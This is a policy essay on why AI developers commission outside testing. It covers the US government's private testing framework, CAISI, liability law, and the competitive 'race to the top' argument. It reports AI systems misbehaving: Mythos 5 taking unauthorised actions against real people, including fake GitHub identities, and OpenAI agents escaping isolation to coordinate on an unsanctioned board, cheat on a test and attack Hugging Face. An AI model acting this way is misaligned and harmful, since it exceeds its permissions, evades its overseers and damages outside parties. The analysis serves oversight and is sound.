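All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it as authority for a compulsory licence. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. A White House official told Axios that the government does not need to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

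Public details of the framework come from anonymous sources. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Developers are to submit versions as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. Officials from several agencies will then review the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit access by the developer's employees.

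A developer that wanted help fixing its model would prefer to submit it earlier, when there is more time to act on the findings. Late submission better suits officials preparing to defend government networks, because they need to know what the released version can do. Limiting employees' access would also hinder a developer that uses its newest models to write code. If these reports are accurate, the companies accepted terms that serve the government's purposes more than their own testing needs.

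| Arrangement | What developers share | When | With whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley understanding, November 2023 | Next-generation models, with the details left open | Before and after release | Participating governments | A statement of the understanding |
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models | Before and after release | The American institute, joined by UK AISI for some tests | Joint reports on two models in late 2024 |
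| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models, often with safeguards reduced | Before and after release | CAISI and staff from other agencies | An announcement that the Commerce Department later removed |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409, August 2026 | Closed models close to launch | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Several agencies | The order, but not the framework or the benchmark |

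The secrecy drew criticism from people with different views on regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that the public cannot rely on a rulebook that only the companies have read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, said a civilian agency should do the work in public view.

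Unpublished rules also favour the companies that know them. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners and that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the agencies' standards and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Until such criteria are published, an outside company that is not chosen has little way of knowing why.

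### The request to hold models back from Britain

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before American partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", Mint reports.

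Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Earlier that month, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models.

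Anthropic's reason is incomplete, because UK AISI tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though it was also restricted to selected American organisations, as eWeek notes. The White House request may explain the change, if it already applied to Mythos 5.1. But between the two models, UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests, including creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its security. It could have held Mythos 5.1 back out of caution or because the disclosure embarrassed it, and the public record doesn't show which reason mattered most.

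UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, cited the test in a letter to a parliamentary committee as evidence that the institute still had access to some of the world's most capable models. The test is compatible with the American official's account if US testers saw the model first, since the White House reportedly asked for priority, not a permanent ban. But priority can still prevent British pre-release testing if American testers finish just before launch.

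A need for outside expertise poorly explains both this request and the handling of Mythos 5.1, since UK AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard. The security of American government systems took priority in the request over the institute's skills and over the British government's interest in knowing about a model before British citizens use it.

The companies' response is weaker evidence of their own wishes, because refusing would have been risky. Earlier in the year the US government had barred Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national. Handing a model to British officials against the White House's wishes could have brought a similar order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner under the new framework.

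Britain had less to bargain with than the United States, because it could offer a developer only expertise and a modest market, while the White House could stop the developer from selling its product abroad. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week, proposing a leading role for UK AISI in global AI safety. His government said the institute was still working closely with American officials and both companies.

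### CAISI's budget, leadership and silence

CAISI, the U.S. agency that Britain had to wait for, was poorly funded. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least 20 times as much per year on its evaluation work with Accenture.

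CAISI also had no permanent leader. Its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job in April after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has also been running the centre.

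Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the centre is badly placed to resist pressure because it has no permanent director.

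CAISI had already stopped publishing most of its findings. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked the companies to hold models back from Britain. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that published results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

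In July, however, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. So American officials could still work with the British and publish the results when the model came from a rival country. But Khanna complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study them.

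The bargain view would predict the pause, since the results go to officials and the public sees little. But officials ordered the pause, so it isn't evidence that developers wanted secrecy. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's report. That suggests it wanted more than an undemanding partner, though it may also have preferred one civilian agency to several security agencies.

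### Anthropic's treatment in 2026

Giving the government early access to models does not guarantee its goodwill. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign with the American institute, in 2024, and had worked with the government on nuclear safeguards, but in 2026 the government treated it worse than any other leading developer.

In June the administration imposed an export control order that barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its newest models. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, the order led the company to pull Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. Meanwhile OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios could not establish why OpenAI was free to proceed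 (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026).

OpenAI faced limits too. Later in June, two White House offices asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, and it agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. According to Gold's source, the company and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

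The government gave one company an order and the other a request, although their models had similar abilities. Testing agreements can't explain the difference, because both companies had signed them in August 2024 and renegotiated them since. Political relations are a more likely explanation, but timing may also have mattered, since Anthropic had already released its models when the order came and OpenAI had not.

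The restrictions on Fable 5 ended, and further cooperation seems to have been part of the settlement. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic's earlier cooperation had not prevented the order, but this agreement suggests that giving the government access to models is partly a condition for being allowed to sell them.

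Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations received early access to their models for security work. CNBC reported that the administration now makes that decision, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. A developer might therefore keep submitting models to government testers just to avoid worse treatment, without expecting any favour in return.

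Anthropic had a separate dispute with the Pentagon that began before these events. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted them for "any lawful purpose". Around March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. A federal appeals court declined to limit the designation temporarily but kept the case for a full decision, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

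The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, so it doesn't show that officials punished Anthropic over testing. But the company's good record with the testers gave it little protection elsewhere in the government. The NSA reportedly used Mythos Preview anyway, and the White House worked on guidance to let other agencies bypass the blacklisting. The model's usefulness probably did more to restore relations than years of pre-release access.

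The dispute is also evidence against the bargain being Anthropic's main motive for testing. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, one of its most powerful customers, over terms of use and lost the business, but kept its testing agreement with CAISI. A company that submitted models mainly to win the government's favour would be unlikely to refuse such a customer.

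## The legal defence account: testing as evidence of reasonable care

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer under ordinary law. On the legal defence account, developers commission outside tests partly so they can later show a court that they took reasonable care. Lawsuits have multiplied since 2025, which makes this motive more plausible now than when outside testing began. But a test report can also help the person suing, so the same legal risk gives a developer's lawyers reasons to advise testing less and putting less in writing.

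### How negligence works

Negligence is the usual ground for claiming compensation after an accident. In American law the claimant has to prove four things:

- duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care
- breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have
- causation: the lack of care led to the harm
- damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates

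Outside testing bears mainly on breach, the question of whether a developer took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this question as a formula. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, omitting the precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. Suppose an outside test would cost a developer $3 million, including the delay, and would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the test would be negligent. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, and skipping the test would be defensible.

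Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a new model is to cause harm, so lawyers will also argue about what other developers do. Following an industry's custom helps a defendant but doesn't prove that it took reasonable care. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. A developer that gave evaluators two days with a model could likewise lose even if its rivals gave no more.

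Industry custom can count against a developer that ignores it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use outside testers, and a company that used none would have to explain to a jury why it skipped a step that its main competitors take. Audit statutes such as Illinois's will strengthen the expectation that developers use outside testers.

### The value of a record made in advance

After an accident, the danger that caused it tends to look obvious. A developer can more easily argue that it wasn't obvious beforehand if it has a dated report from specialists who looked for the danger and didn't find it. Jurors may also believe an outside evaluator more readily than the company's own employees.

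OpenAI has answered a legal accusation by pointing to its tests. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that the company had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson replied that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" and had not shown the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which would have triggered the safeguards. OpenAI based this on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. An outside evaluator's agreement would have strengthened the reply.

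OpenAI cited outside work more directly in November 2026, when California sued it over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, listed "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had commissioned the independent report itself (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

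A report written after the attack cannot prove that OpenAI took care beforehand. It may still matter because California wants a court order changing how the company tests, and a judge will want to know what it has already changed. However, Charnock and colleagues note that METR and Redwood Research, which spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

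### Why a lawyer might advise against testing

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery in the California case could produce a fuller account of what happened. A claimant's lawyer would look for documents such as an evaluator's report.

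Such a report can prove that the developer knew of a danger, and claimants already use developers' own words for this purpose. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a statement about catastrophic harm that Anthropic had filed with the US securities regulator two days earlier. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also told investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. These disclosures protect Anthropic because investors can sue a company that hides its risks, but a victim's lawyer could present them to a jury as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

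Lawyers can keep some documents out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts or covers an ordinary pre-release test, because the purpose of such a test is to help decide whether to release a model. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had supervised the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

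A cautious lawyer might therefore hire the evaluator through a law firm, ask for an oral briefing and limit the test to questions the company expects to answer well. All these precautions make the test less useful to engineers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties that create legal risk. They recommend agreeing in advance how to handle publication, redactions and "legally compelled disclosure", because a confidentiality agreement won't normally excuse an evaluator from obeying a court order.

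Avoiding tests does not reliably keep a danger hidden, however. AI companies disclosed some of their agents' breakouts in 2026 only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If outsiders found a danger that a developer had chosen not to test for, the developer would have no testing record to show that it had taken care.

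### One finding, fixed and ignored

Suppose an evaluator tests a new AI agent three weeks before launch. In 3 of 50 trials the agent finds a stranger's password in a public file and uses it to log in to that person's computer. The evaluator reports this in writing. Four months after launch, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's appointment system, and the hospital sues. (The case and its figures are invented.)

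Suppose first that the developer postponed the launch by ten days, retrained the model and had the evaluator run 200 more trials, which produced no break-ins. Its lawyer presents the report, the delay and the clean retest as evidence of reasonable care. The hospital's lawyer replies that 200 trials were too few, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, or 15,000 break-ins in a million similar tasks. She adds that the agent guessed the hospital's password, and that the evaluator's finding should have prompted a wider search for such behaviour. The developer probably has the better case, since the law requires only reasonable precautions.

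If a manager reads the same report and launches on schedule, the hospital's lawyer begins with the report, which proves that the developer knew its agent broke into computers. She points out that a ten-day delay would have allowed a repair. On top of compensation, she may also ask for punitive damages, which many states allow when a company consciously disregards a known danger. The developer's lawyer argues that the test was artificial, that the evaluator had a version without safeguards and that the manager relied on the filters in the released product. That may be true, but without a retest the developer has little evidence that the filters would have worked.

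A developer that never ran the test would fall between these two. It could claim that it did not foresee the danger, and the hospital would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for it. Testing therefore improves a developer's legal position only if the developer acts on the results. American courts generally don't let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because that could discourage companies from making them. No similar rule covers warnings a company received before the accident.

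### What claimants allege about testing

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known suit to challenge a developer's testing. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. Their claims include negligence and a defective product. They allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to beat a Google announcement in May 2024, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

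Even if the Raines prove that OpenAI cut its testing short, they must still connect this to their son's death by persuading a jury that longer testing would have revealed how the model behaved in conversations like his and that OpenAI would have changed the model. Outside tests for biological or hacking dangers would not help OpenAI much, because they don't address the harm the family is suing over.

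Florida cites Adam Raine's death in its own suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the ten counts. OpenClassActions' summary of the suit, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, says the state alleges that OpenAI rushed out models without adequate safety testing. Attorney General James Uthmeier also accused the company of ignoring "internal and external" safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If Florida can prove that OpenAI ignored such warnings, those from outsiders will be evidence for the state.

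Strict liability makes a company pay for some kinds of harm, such as harm from a defective product, however careful it was. A record of tests is therefore less useful as a defence, and so is ignorance of the danger. Because the developer must pay either way, it has more reason to find dangers early. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued since 2024 that courts should apply strict liability to the dangers of advanced AI, partly because nobody knows how to make such models reliably safe, so claimants can seldom name the precaution that would have prevented an accident.

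### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns harm that happened during testing. The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove negligence, but it argues much as a negligence claimant would. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

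The opening paragraphs of the complaint focus on OpenAI's own tests and its assurances, which the state calls misleading, that it conducted them securely. They do not mention outside evaluators. Any developer that advertises its testing faces a similar risk, because a published account of careful tests supports the defence in a negligence case, but in an unfair competition case the state can sue over the account itself if it is inaccurate.

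California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might instead count each person misled as a violation. Giving up the profits California seeks and having to change its testing under a court order would probably matter more to OpenAI.

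The dispute is partly about disclosure. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Myrow adds that 15 other states have demanded that the company preserve its records of the attack. The public may see few of those records if the case settles before trial.

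No court had ruled on California's allegations when the state filed them. In October, Attorney General Rob Bonta said developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including "during model testing and development" (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If courts agree, outside testing will carry legal risks too, since some of the 2026 incidents happened in evaluators' test environments.

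### Certificates as a legal shield

Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have let a developer use certification by a state-approved body as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Such a defence gives developers a strong reason to seek outside review, but it can also protect a careless company whose certifier missed something. A developer that wanted only the legal protection would look for the most lenient certifier.

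Governor Newsom signed a different version in September 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators apply to the state's Government Operations Agency and must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the title need the designation by 2028, but developers don't have to use them. The summary by Kalkar and colleagues lists no protection from lawsuits. A developer could still tell a jury that it hired a designated evaluator, but the jury would decide how much weight to give this.

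OpenAI endorsed the bill that month. If its main interest in outside review were legal protection, it would have had little reason to support a version without the shield.

### Insurers

Insurers that pay for accidents have their own reason to demand tests. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed a laboratory that tested electrical goods, and its approval became a common condition of sale. Something similar could happen with AI. If insurers refused to cover developers without an outside test, developers that wanted cover would have to commission one, even if their lawyers saw no need for it.

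So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies across 49 states. Some specialised policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, which is a poor fit for general-purpose models. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. There is little sign that insurers require external testing before covering frontier developers.

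The amount of insurance available is also small. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering drawing on roughly $60 billion of investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

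A developer that insures itself keeps the savings when a test prevents an accident. But it cannot lose more than it owns, so the law gives it no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than one that would just bankrupt it. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of such a disaster, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still can. Without such a measure, fear of lawsuits is weakest for the catastrophic dangers that outside evaluators mostly study.

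### How far liability explains present practice

Developers publicise their outside tests the way a defence lawyer would want, naming respected evaluators, dating the work and emphasising the problems they fixed. But they would do the same to impress customers, and no court is known to have decided how much weight such a record deserves. Liability also cannot explain how the practice began, since OpenAI worked with outsiders on GPT-2 years before these suits.

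Outside tests are a poor match for the lawsuits developers face. Reuters reported that by November 2026 eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and people had filed more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A developer that commissioned outside tests mainly for legal defence would focus on how its chatbot treats distressed or violent users, but the best-known evaluators study biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Hacking tests are relevant to California's suit, which was the first by a state over an AI agent's cyberattacks.

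The timing of tests doesn't fit the legal defence account well either. Anthropic gave evaluators less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left it little time to fix any problems they found. A lawyer would want a company to avoid learning of problems so late.

Legal caution may explain the limits on testing better than it explains the testing itself. These limits include confidentiality agreements, narrow scopes and the developer's right to approve a report. Developers also impose them to protect trade secrets, so the limits alone don't show that lawyers influenced them. After California sued, OpenAI announced agreements that same week with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Each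 could later receive a subpoena, so limiting the evidence against it was probably not OpenAI's first concern.

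## The competitive account: testing as a signal to rivals and the public

External testing produces reports that a court could later demand, so a developer that commissions it must expect something in return. On the competitive account, the developer gains a better reputation with customers, recruits and the public, and its rivals then copy the practice to protect their own reputations. Anthropic has built its public strategy on this idea, which it calls a "race to the top".

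### Anthropic's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial pressure can also start a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners to keep up. The race to the top is meant to use the same pressure to improve safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how responsible practices spread between competing companies. Some people choose a company because of a practice it has adopted, and its rivals adopt the practice too when they see what they are losing. His main example is hiring. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sees a similar effect less often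 with customers and the media.

Law is the last stage. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June 2026 Amodei thought they were no longer enough. According to The Decoder, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block a dangerous model. Anthropic's (2026) framework, published that month, lists engaging external evaluators among developers' duties. Such a law would add few obligations for a company that already uses external evaluators, and it would bind rivals that don't care about their reputation.

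Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### When a signal is informative

The argument works only if outsiders can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Developers' own statements don't help, because a careless developer can make the same ones. The economist Michael Spence set out the general condition in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can infer ability from a degree, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to earn. Likewise, an outside test is informative if it burdens a careless developer so much more than a careful one that the careless developer would rather go without it.

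Suppose that a reputation for care is worth $50 million to any developer, and that a thorough external test costs $10 million in staff time and delay. The evaluators can publish whatever they find, and a damaging finding costs the developer another $100 million in lost sales. The test costs a careful developer with a 10% chance of such a finding $20 million on average, and a careless one with a 60% chance $70 million. Only the careful developer gains by volunteering, so the public can take volunteering as a sign of care.

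If the test is shortened to two days, it costs $1 million and finds a tenth as many problems. The average cost falls to $2 million for the careful developer and $7 million for the careless one, so both volunteer. If the test stays thorough but the evaluators are not allowed to publish, each developer pays $10 million and both still volunteer.

A developer that may publish only favourable results has a similar advantage. The careless developer gets a clean report 40% of the time, so testing is worth $20 million to it on average, more than the $10 million the test costs. If half of all developers are careless, nearly a third of the clean reports will come from them. A shrewd customer would treat a missing report as a bad sign, but only if they knew a test had taken place.

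Spending a lot on evaluation is weak evidence of care, because a careless company with enough money could match the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture. Accepting the risk that evaluators will leak trade secrets is also weak evidence, because careful and careless developers both face it. Findings that a developer cannot suppress hurt a careless developer more, so Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings is stronger evidence of care than its budget.

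Anthropic's August 2026 risk report passes the same test fairly well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, found in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it revealed a lot of new information the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He was reassured on the condition that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, which readers can't check.

Outsiders must also be able to see what a developer gives up. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk,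 so the delay is probably real. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution.

### The Hugging Face breach and the September pledges

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test. METR thought they wanted to understand how the scoring program worked more than they wanted to steal the answers.

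The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup. But the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and other companies, including Anthropic, had seen similar but less severe incidents.

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that every developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

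Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first on its own. It would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination among governments. Amodei also called on governments to require rival companies to match the first step.

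Altman answered the same day. He agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", said evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and promised OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

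Other companies soon joined in. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which credits Musk, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft with calling for embedded evaluators. By then it was also public that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared body to test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that an essay Hassabis wrote in July had prompted those talks, so they began before Amodei's essay. The White House Accord followed on 29 September and had looser wording about outside auditors.

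### What the companies had delivered by the end of November

| Company | Promise in September 2026 | Delivery by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access" | Six METR employees inside the company since October, with some material off limits; narrower work by SecureBio; Accenture's work at an early stage |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with employee-like access, as at Anthropic | Agreements with four evaluators, signed on 16 November, with access that depends on each project |
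| Google and xAI | Support for embedding from Hassabis and Musk; the Accord's pledge on outside auditors | The Accord sets no date, so its pledge had not fallen due |
| Meta and Nvidia | The Accord's pledge on outside auditors | As for Google and xAI |
| Microsoft | Support for embedding from Nadella | Not a signatory of the Accord, so it had no pledge there to keep |

Anthropic came close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, METR. METR's team has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but Reuters reports that it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing AI faster does not count towards the promise. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the work behind that finding was separate and had begun well before the promise.

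OpenAI took 65 days to sign its agreements with outside evaluators, about twice the 33 days Anthropic took to give METR access, and it offered less. It gives evaluators access "based on what each evaluation needs". Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. To thezvi, this suggested that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, though he hoped the pilot would lead to it.

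The episode only partly supports the idea of a race to the top. OpenAI would probably have brought in more outsiders that autumn regardless of what Anthropic did, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks, and METR and Redwood Research had already come in to investigate. Anthropic's essay seems to have influenced the level of access that Altman promised, which is the part of the promise OpenAI has not yet kept.

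### Earlier cases of matching

The spread of safety frameworks is the clearest precedent. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In 2025 Amodei noted that all three companies voluntarily published such policies and gave outside researchers early access, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Later that year, California required large developers to publish their frameworks. In about two years, a voluntary practice had become a norm and then a law, as Amodei's argument predicts.

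Governments also encouraged companies to publish frameworks. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish them, so later frameworks may owe more to that pledge than to competition. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low scores, which showed that their content was thinner than the popularity of publishing them suggests.

Published outside evaluations also spread. After METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several developers at once. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant and a single public report, and the participants approved which non-public details METR could disclose. Their approval makes the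 public report a weaker signal, but a careless developer would still have had reason to refuse METR access to its internal models.

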